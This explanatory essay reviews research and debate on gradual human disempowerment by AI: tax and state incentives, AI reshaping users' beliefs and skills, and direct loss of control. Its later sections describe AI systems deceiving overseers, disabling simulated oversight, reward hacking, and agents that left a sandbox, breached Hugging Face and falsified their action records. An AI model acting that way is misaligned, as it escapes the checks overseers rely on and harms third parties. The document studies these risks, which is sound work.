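Governments need their citizens' taxes. If the government in the example takes 30% of all income, workers at first supply 18 out of 30, or 60% of its revenue. After the change, they supply 30 out of 600, or 5%. They pay more tax than before, but the government could lose all of it and still keep 95% of its revenue. It would have less reason to care whether they were educated, healthy or employed.

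Governments also need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. In December 1989 the Romanian army, which had been shooting at protesters, changed sides, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power within hours. Armed drones and surveillance software would lack the family ties that can make soldiers and police unwilling to act against protesters. Kulveit and colleagues expect these technologies to make protest much less effective, and perhaps to let a government stop unrest before it starts.

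*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), by contrast, argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because they would have to rely on systems they could not fully control while facing growing numbers of redundant, disaffected citizens. This is a good reason to doubt that such states would be stable, but a weaker reason to expect that citizens would regain influence, since a government can also be overthrown by its own generals or AI systems.

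In a democracy, the loss of influence could be harder to see. Elections would continue, but votes would decide less, because ministers would choose between options that AI systems had prepared and officials would approve laws that AI had drafted. Citizens might also need an AI system to find out what the law required of them.

### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues support their argument about taxes with the example of rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their people. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and its citizens have less claim to be consulted. *Position* (2026), a proposal for a tax on AI use, applies the comparison to AI. It recommends passing the tax early, before governments lose their incentive to share the proceeds.

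Political scientists disagree about how much dependence on oil weakens democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries more dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969 and has remained one, so the institutions a country has before the money arrives seem to matter a great deal. Several Gulf monarchies give citizens generous services and public jobs but little political power, which is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment.

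The comparison with oil states also understates how independent of its people a government could become. Even the richest oil state needs people to work as police officers, guards and clerks, while a government with sufficiently capable AI might not.

In other ways the comparison overstates the danger. Oil lies in a known place where the state can seize it, but AI profits belong to companies, many of them abroad. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that foreign oil companies needed governments' permission to reach the oil, whereas AI companies present themselves as supplying the resource. Most countries would therefore resemble oil importers. Their governments would have no windfall that would let them ignore their citizens, though they might depend heavily on a few foreign suppliers.

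### How one loss speeds up the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state, which people normally expect to restrain each other, can also corrupt each other. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their profits to influence legislation and public attitudes to smoking. An AI company could do the same to weaken rules on automation. Weaker rules would let firms automate more jobs and buy more AI, which would give the company more money to spend on lobbying and persuasion.

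Remedies for one loss of influence may cause another. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of employers, and the state can threaten to stop the payments. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they may read. Giving voters more direct control over the state would make it easier for that content to sway policy.

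*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral begins with culture, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It cites social media as proof that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the evidence does not support so strong a claim. In a large experiment around the 2020 American election, giving Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months barely changed their political attitudes.

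Feedback alone doesn't explain why things would get worse. One question in the critical notes is why three institutions that start out serving people wouldn't keep each other that way. A wealthy public, for example, can elect a government that protects its wealth. A downward spiral needs a constant push, which in this argument comes from competition. For the argument to hold, firms and states that hand over more to AI must reliably beat those that hand over less, even when people can see the harm.

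### Owners, office-holders and voters

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the most detailed objections. If machines do all the work, the income goes to the people who own the machines. Competition would not force these owners to let AI systems own anything, because an owner can leave all the investing to AI and still keep the profits. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax most of it. The piece concludes that power would probably end up with a small number of people.

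Kulveit answered that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A co-author added that someone with a job can recover from losing her savings, but someone who lives on savings may starve if she loses them. The co-author also pointed out that most Americans and Canadians could not legally invest in the leading private AI companies at the time. This last reply seems to help the critic, because it explains why a few investors would get richer than everyone else, but not why AI systems would get richer than people.

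According to the notes, it is difficult to see how the presidents and company heads who control AI could also lose power if it does what they want. Kulveit thinks a government's AI would serve the government as an institution, not the person who leads it. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, although the monarchy has lost the large say it once had in how to spend them. If the AI served the president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects citizens and officials would resist.

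Another commenter objected that the British monarchy's loss of power looks more like a forcible takeover than gradual disempowerment. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne in a revolution. Later kings gave up the rest of their power more peacefully, but they knew what had happened to their predecessors. The example still supports Kulveit's narrower point that a person can keep an office after losing the power that came with it.

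If a few hundred people keep control of AI and everyone else loses influence, the critic calls this concentration of power, but nearly everyone is in the same position as if AI had taken over from the elite too. The difference matters more for remedies, because an oligarch will eventually die, and voters can tax him or take him to court.

### Would AI warn people, and could they act?

People with truthful AI advisers should recognize the danger in advance. According to the notes, if researchers solve alignment, leaders could ask a superintelligent assistant whether their policies would end in disaster, and ordinary people could have AI systems that represent their interests. The process would also be slow enough for people to study it and respond.

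The best reply to this argument may come from the critic. Customers may prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies would sell those. Employees would come to believe that their products are honest, and people who warn otherwise would look like political enemies. Stopping this would not require solving a technical problem, but nobody would profit from doing it. The critic finds this scenario more convincing than expected but still unlikely, because companies need accurate answers for their own work.

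A warning is also useless to people who can't act on it. Climate scientists have warned governments clearly for decades, yet global greenhouse-gas emissions are much higher than they were in 1990. An AI representative's warnings would similarly be of little use to a client who had nothing to bargain with. The representative might also face thousands of copies of a better model working for the other side.

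The notes' case for optimism about regulation is that only a few countries and companies lead in AI. They deal with each other repeatedly, so each has a reason to keep its promises, and AI might help them negotiate and check agreements. Kulveit and colleagues think restrictions will mostly buy time. The more profit a rule prevents, the more firms gain by evading it, and a country that limits AI on its own may fall behind one that doesn't. Even leaders who want to cooperate can fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

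The critic guesses that all of humanity is about ten times less likely to lose power despite alignment being solved than to face extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimates a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. Neither number is based on data or a model.

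Some people deny that handing over control would be bad. On one view, refusing to rely on wiser, well-aligned AI would be like letting a ten-year-old make important decisions. In a reply to Kulveit's (2025) forum post *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett gives the example of the aristocracy, which lost influence during the industrial revolution without most people thinking the world had become worse. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, whose welfare clearly counted. Whether the comparison holds depends on what AI systems would do with their power and whether they have welfare at all.

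### Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms

Gradual harm could also end in a sudden collapse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a superintelligence abruptly seizing control, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is a thought experiment set in 2040, not a forecast. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made reasoned public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments can't coordinate a response because nobody trusts official information, and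 regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that does not require such a shock. In their account, the electricity stays on, output keeps growing, and people may live comfortably in a civilisation they no longer direct. Evidence for one account therefore does not necessarily support the other. For example, a fragile power grid makes Kasirzadeh's scenario more likely but has little to do with whether voters still have influence.

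Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that the damage becomes permanent. She also considers the objection that nobody could predict how so many harms would combine, and replies that this complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring and simulation. But she does not say where the critical thresholds lie, so an observer could not yet tell whether a society was approaching one.

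### The missing resistance

In August 2026 the Czech philosopher Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticised both accounts for not specifying the social mechanisms involved, by which he means the recurring ways people and institutions respond to a technology and change its course. In his view, Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes only positive feedback, in which harm leads to more harm, and leaves out negative feedback, in which harm provokes a response that limits it.

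People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. A sound bank can fail if enough customers think it is about to and withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if the real cause was a bad business decision. Jedlička expects rival camps to form, with employees and investors whose income depends on AI defending it and people who have lost work or independence opposing it. Close attachment to AI companions might lead some people to defend AI, while others would resent machines that seemed to limit their freedom.

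He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Recent examples include hunger strikes against AI development and the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, who demanded rules on AI. The local opposition that led developers to cancel American data-centre projects in early 2026 also fits his argument.

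These cases are good evidence that people resist, but the evidence that resistance works is mixed. The British government used troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking a capital crime, and Jedlička himself says the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. The Hollywood writers won limits on AI, but they had leverage because the studios still needed them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, such leverage disappears as AI improves. So resistance might succeed early but fail if people wait until most of them have lost their work.

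Jedlička also doubts that countries will follow the same path. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party controls both companies and public debate. Early choices can also become hard to undo. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled which width of railway track would prevail, and today's decisions about AI could last in the same way, whether they preserve human oversight or remove it. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a country that keeps people in charge may lose out to its rivals. How serious that is depends on the kind of rivalry. Europe could probably keep human judges and clerks even if that reduced growth somewhat, but it would find it harder to keep relying on slow human decisions in air defence if an enemy had automated its attack.

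Jedlička somewhat overstates his charge that the two accounts contain only positive feedback. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries on the way to collapse, and says it is an open question when negative feedback can no longer contain a crisis. Her scenario includes riots, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution. But resistance in these accounts always fails or makes matters worse, and Jedlička is right that neither paper adequately explains why.

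Jedlička himself proposes a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by people expecting a technological singularity, the point at which AI would transform everything. If enough people believe that such AI is coming, they may change how companies build it, or stop them, before it exists. The campaigns for a pause could be an early sign of this, though Jedlička uses the term only for responses strong enough to redirect AI development. He does not claim to predict a social singularity. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before an uprising interrupted them, that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power, and that societies may not correct their course just because they have done so before. His paper therefore gives reason to think people are less likely to lose power smoothly, but it does not show that a rougher path would end better.

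### What would count as evidence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of national income that go to labour and to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how much of what people read and watch is made by AI. These figures would show how far societies rely on AI, but would not by themselves show that people have lost influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

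A falling labour share would therefore not show by itself that people had lost influence, because they might own the machines or control the government that taxes the machines. The argument would be stronger if governments also became less responsive as wage taxes shrank, for example by cutting schools and health care that most voters wanted to keep and the state could easily afford. The best test would compare countries with similar constitutions but different sources of revenue. The argument would also be stronger if firms with serious human oversight kept losing business to firms without it, or if officials approved nearly everything that AI drafted, including errors that a careful reader would catch.

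The argument would look weaker if people without wages kept their political influence, as pensioners have so far. A good test would be whether a law that gave every citizen a share of AI profits survived several changes of government after most people had stopped working. Another would be whether institutions reversed their use of AI, for example if a tax office withdrew an AI system after complaints and went back to human staff. Jedlička's view would gain support if protests changed how companies used AI even in industries that no longer needed the protesters' labour.

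## How using AI changes people's skills, beliefs and preferences

People who keep their incomes and votes may still come to want different things after years of using AI. This is the most literal form of the worry that people will have to adapt to machines, and the change could happen without anyone planning it. If a company trains a system to win approval or attention, the system may change its users' tastes because that can be easier than satisfying their existing ones.

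### How a system can gain by changing its users

Suppose a news app earns a point for every minute a reader spends on it, and its developers train it to maximise points over two days. The reader likes long reports and would spend 20 minutes a day on them. The app could instead show him angry political clips. On the first day he dislikes them and leaves after 10 minutes, but by the second he has come to like them and watches for an hour. The reports earn 40 points and the clips 70, so training favours the clips, even though nobody told the app to change the reader's tastes.

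*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts this argument in mathematical form. Developers usually train a system on one fixed scoring rule that represents what the user wants. The paper's model has a separate rule for each state of mind the user might be in, and the system's actions can move the user from one state to another.

In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates them at first, so the first one scores −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. If doing nothing scores zero, the system breaks even after two steps and is ahead from the third, so a system that maximises Bob's total score over three or more steps will always convert him. They also prove a more general result for cases where the user has two possible states of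 mind and can't return to the original one. If the user's long-run average score is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

Judging everything by what the user wanted at the start doesn't solve the problem, because the system could then keep people from changing. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers asked him, the system would keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to have doubts. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Making the system look only one step ahead isn't enough either, because clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later.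 Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each can either encourage influence that people might object to or make the system too cautious to be of much use.

The argument shows what training could reward, but the result depends on the numbers. If the reader had deleted the news app after the first angry clip, the app would have done better with the reports. So it matters how people respond when a system flatters them or takes over their decisions.

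### What Claude's users approve of

The largest study of this, *Who's in Charge?*, covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over their moral judgements or personal decisions. They could rarely see what a user really valued, so they mostly measured the potential for harm.

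Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's picture of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. In some of these cases, Claude told people that everyday coincidences confirmed someone was spying on them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

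Users usually asked for this help. They wanted to know whether a partner was abusive, or exactly what to text someone they were dating, and many seem to have sent Claude's words unchanged. In 0.018% of conversations, a user showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by sending such a message and regretting it. In 0.048%, a user had apparently adopted a false belief, and most of these people went on believing it.

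The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. But they gave ratings well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values, often because they already regretted it. A company that trains its models on immediate reactions may therefore learn that people like being told what to do, but not how they feel about it later.

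*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises experiments published in Science in 2026, in which Cheng and colleagues found that flattering AI could make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel. The flattery also increased their trust in the AI and their dependence on it.

So users sometimes reward answers that harm them, but this doesn't show that training makes such answers more common. *Who's in Charge?* includes a test of a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and that developers use to score a chatbot during training. Using the model to choose among Claude's answers didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common.

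Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which has an interest in low numbers, and outsiders cannot check the private conversations. The other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they may have favored high numbers. Claude models screened and rated the conversations. Their ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The researchers analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not distinguish a person who asked Claude for instructions every day from someone who asked once.

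### Persuasion on request

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested what happens when someone tells AI to change people's minds, an instruction nobody had given Claude with those users. In most of their experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with AI about something unrelated.

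The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies themselves, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the average change in agreement compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
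| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it can write. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants' suspicion that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

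AI could also persuade people to give money. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat. Canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the same charity for seven years raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. Among participants reached again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effects on donations were also undetectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation therefore has little lasting influence. Talking to the same chatbot every day might affect someone much more, but these experiments did not test that. They may also overstate the effect of one conversation in ordinary life, because participants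 were paid to argue with a chatbot for a quarter of an hour.

These results are more about the power of whoever writes an AI's instructions than about AI changing people for its own ends. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its developers could still decide which positions it argued for. This is close to LeCun's fear that a few organisations will control what people read and believe.

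### Influence that people don't notice

AI can also change people's judgement when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers labelled sets "sad" 65% of the time.

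The program exaggerated the error because this helped it predict the answers. When a set of faces is hard to read, the more common answer is more likely to be right. As a check, the researchers trained the program on random answers, 53% of which were "sad". The faces could no longer help it predict the answers, and the program answered "sad" every time.

A new group then did the task with the program, giving their own answer to each set before seeing the program's. Their share of "sad" answers rose from 49.9% before they used the program to 61% by the last round. There was no such drift when the answers they saw came from other people instead. One reason is that people gave the AI's answers more weight, changing their own a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them but only 11% of the time when another person did.

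AI can improve judgement in the same way. When people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, using an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm shifted their estimates toward its bias by a comparable amount, but they thought it had influenced them less than the accurate one. So people may learn from whatever system they use without being able to tell whether it is improving their judgement or making it worse.

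Something similar has happened to speech. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, listed the words that ChatGPT tends to add when it edits a text, such as "delve" and "meticulous". In a later version of the study, they searched for these words in 737,083 hours of unscripted podcast conversation. They estimated how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT by combining data on other words that ChatGPT does not favour and whose use had followed the same trend before its release.

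In science and technology podcasts, 28 of the 36 words ChatGPT favours most became more common after its release, though only 13 of these increases were statistically credible. "Delve" was about 44% more common than expected 13 to 18 months after the release. It then became notorious as a sign of AI writing, and newer OpenAI models used it less. By early 2026 it was 15% less common in these podcasts than expected. "Boast" and "meticulous" have stayed popular.

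Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". A few minutes later, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

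People pick up words from each other to a similar degree, so the effect on any one person is ordinary. But a few chatbots talk to hundreds of millions of people and can nudge them all towards the same words, which is unusual. Picking up a word like "mug" is harmless, but Yakura and colleagues worry that habits of thought could spread in the same way. They have not shown that this happens.

### Doctors and Go players

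The best-known study of lost skills concerns colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. The Decoder reports that they compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some from before the centres introduced it and some from after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

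The true drop could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study was not an experiment, so the doctors might have been busier in the later months or seen patients who differed in other ways. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, said the result surprised him and he suspected overreliance on AI was partly responsible, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune.

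The later examinations took place within about three months of AI being introduced, which seems too soon for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to the software's prompts and searched less carefully without them. If so, regular practice without AI might restore their performance. A beginner who has always worked with the software would be in a worse position, like the office juniors whose training tasks now go to AI.

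Patients may still be better off overall. In the British COLO-DETECT trial, which The Hospitalist describes, doctors found more adenomas per examination with AI's help. A hospital where the software always works might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill. The loss matters when the software fails or the doctor has to notice something it missed.

AI has also made some experts better at working without it. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players of the board game Go between 1950 and 2021. They used a program that plays better than any human to estimate how much each move changed the player's chances of winning. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol.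 Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in their games.

The players did more than memorise the computer's moves. About 60% of human moves differed from the program's choice, and these improved too. Moves also improved in the middle of the game, where nearly every position is new to the players.

The difference between the doctors and the Go players is probably due to how they used AI. A Go professional studies with a program at home and then has to play without it against someone who has done the same. The doctors had AI available during their ordinary work. Go games also have a clear winner, so players soon find out whether their study is helping.

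Even deliberate study doesn't always help. Hackenburg and colleagues let the debaters spend eight hours with the AI that had beaten them, and showed them what it would have said in their place. The debaters then wrote longer messages with more facts, but the small gain in persuasiveness could have been due to chance. People could learn some of the ideas that made AlphaGo strong, but AI's advantage in the debates was its speed, and people can't learn to write 294 words in a second.

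### When a change costs people their autonomy

People have always changed to suit their tools. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warns that writing will make people forgetful. Calculators left many adults unable to do long division, and few seem to mind. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of sailors who can no longer steer by the stars because they have satellite navigation. On the paper's account, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values.

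This is a good answer to anyone who thinks every lost skill is a tragedy, but it is a weaker answer to concerns about flattery and persuasion. Calculators and maps do not adjust what they show to please people or keep their attention. Newspapers and advertisers have long tried to change what people want, but they have to print the same page for everyone, whereas a chatbot can respond to each person's doubts as they come up.

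Whether a change is adaptation or a loss of autonomy depends largely on whether the person would endorse it, can reverse it, and had a choice, though none of these criteria is easy to apply.

It is difficult to judge a change by whether the person endorses it, because the change may also alter the person's standards. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might soothe her worries about her health instead of improving her diet. She would then be sincerely content eating fast food, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

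People often come to value things they once dismissed, as a teenager bored by opera may do, so asking only the earlier self doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues propose accepting influence only if every version of the person would consider the outcome at least as good as having no AI system. This standard protects Bob from conspiracy theories, but it would also rule out much teaching and therapy, since some version of the person might object.

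It is more practical to ask whether people would still approve of a change if they knew how it came about. Someone would probably not mind learning that a chatbot had taught him to say "mug", but he would probably be angry to learn that an app had made him bitter about politics to hold his attention.

Some changes are easy to reverse. "Delve" went out of fashion, and most of the persuasion wore off within a year. But a person who ends a marriage because a chatbot called the other spouse toxic may not be able to undo it. People also need to see a reason to reverse a change, and most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs didn't see one.

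Individuals only partly control whether they use AI or are influenced by it. Go players decide for themselves how to study, but a hospital usually decides whether its doctors work with AI. A podcaster who has never used ChatGPT can pick up its vocabulary from guests who use it every day. Refusing a technology also becomes harder as other people adopt it. Living without a car, for example, is hard in a suburb designed for drivers. Similarly, a job applicant who writes her own letters may lose out to people who use AI to send ten times as many.

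Many experts expect people to have less say in the future. For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) of Elon University surveyed 386 experts about life with AI, out of more than 4,000 invited. Of those who responded, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and society within ten years, and 45% thought people would have little or no resilience to such change. They worried most about the loss of human agency. Many expected most people to accept AI's influence without feeling any need to resist.

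These answers are opinions about the future from the fewer than one in ten who chose to reply, and Anderson and Rainie call the exercise non-scientific. The most striking answer is also hard to interpret because of how the question was worded. Of those who replied, 56% said that significantly more advanced AI will "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. That wording groups control with much weaker effects, such as a weather forecast's influence on whether people take an umbrella.

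## How AI systems could slip out of human control directly

People could also lose control of AI without any slow change in their work, politics or tastes. An AI system might hide what it is doing, disable the software that monitors it and keep running when its makers try to switch it off. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio calls this active loss of control. Passive loss of control, in which people lose control by relying on AI for so many decisions, is close to gradual disempowerment.

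Bengio's group reserves the term "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". A chatbot that unexpectedly threatens a user would not qualify if its owner can still switch it off. In September, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI defined the term more loosely, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A system that nobody could stop for a weekend might meet the UN's definition but not the stricter one. Experts can therefore agree about what happened in an incident but disagree about whether anyone lost control.

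### Why adaptation would stop

People mostly adapt to a technology by making mistakes and correcting them, as American states eventually did with factory injuries. This only works while people can still change the rules. If an AI system could stop them from changing how it operates, they could not correct the mistakes they had already made.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats "extremely costly" and "impossible" as very different cases. Suppose a system had spread through the world's data centres, and governments could remove it only by shutting them all down for a month. Hospitals, banks and food suppliers would suffer badly, but people could then rebuild with better rules. If governments could not remove the system at all, the outcome would be locked in indefinitely. People might survive, but they would no longer run the world. By contrast, the survivors of a disaster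 that killed millions but left people in charge could at least learn from it.

People living through such an event might not know which case they were in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as having no "clear path to regaining control", which a government could more easily judge at the time.

### Three conditions

Bengio's group names three conditions that would all have to be met. The first is capability. A system would need to be able to deceive its overseers, carry out long plans without help, and survive attempts to shut it down, for instance by copying itself to other computers.

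An AI system would also need a tendency to use these abilities against people's wishes. Someone might instruct it to, but researchers worry more that training could produce the tendency by accident. In one experiment, rewarding a system for answers that human judges approved of made it better at convincing them its answers were correct, but its answers were not correct more often. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

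Neither system was trying to gain power, but the concern is that power helps with almost any goal. A switched-off system cannot finish its task, and one with more computers and passwords can often finish sooner. A capable system might therefore resist shutdown or seek more access even if its goal was as simple as collecting coins. Researchers call this instrumental power-seeking, because the system seeks power only as a means to its goal.

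The last condition is an environment that gives the system an opportunity. What matters is how important the connected systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot can't rent new servers, however deceptive it is, but an agent that manages a company's cloud computing may be able to. (An agent is an AI model that can take actions, such as running programs, with little supervision.)

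In February, the group judged that existing systems fell well short of the capabilities needed to escape human control. Agents failed at long tasks and lost track of their progress. The worrying behaviour appeared mainly in laboratory tests, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then lied about it. Models that behaved this way usually failed in basic ways or were caught by the researchers.

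Experts also disagree about how to read the laboratory results. Bengio's group says that leading models are starting to recognise reliably when someone is testing them, which would let them behave well only during tests. An October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), describes the evidence for this awareness as highly contested. A model that seems to recognise a test may only be recognising text about it from its training. The review finds better support for strategic deception and for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. It rates the plausibility of loss of control as weak on present evidence, but attributes this to immature tests and warns against concluding that the risk is low.

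### Seven hundred agents

In July, OpenAI's models left a closed test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems, giving researchers evidence from outside the laboratory. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

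OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test. Some tasks were impossible, which the test's developers had not intended. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR concluded that the agents attacked another company mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Early reports had suggested that they were looking for the answers. The agents had already found a way to produce passing answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI had not set up any such check.

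The breach is strong evidence of what AI agents can do. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the records it examined, though the alterations were all small trials. This went well beyond the crude laboratory behaviour that Bengio's group described five months earlier. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, OpenAI did not detect unusual activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

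Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one other refused because it judged the activity malicious. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse, whether their conduct was part of a wider pattern, or how training had produced it. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to look for root causes after serious incidents and thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

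The breach also shows that the three conditions are not independent. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents off the internet, but they got there anyway. A sufficiently capable system can create its own opportunity by getting past the limits on its environment, and those limits then no longer protect people.

None of this was a lasting loss of control. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, Hugging Face cut off the rest a day later, and OpenAI deactivated the main model involved. Regaining control was embarrassing and laborious but not extremely costly. Stuart Russell nevertheless told an audience in India in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and that the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. METR did not investigate that part of the incident, though OpenAI has said agents gained administrator rights on some of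 its internal systems. Russell's description fits the UN panel's definition better than the stricter one.

Dario Amodei expects the next such group of agents to be much more dangerous. In September he wrote that within six to 12 months, one could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Damage on that scale would probably count as extremely costly. But the agents would have to keep operating while people around the world tried to remove them, and the July breach provides little evidence that they could.

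### Other incidents of 2026

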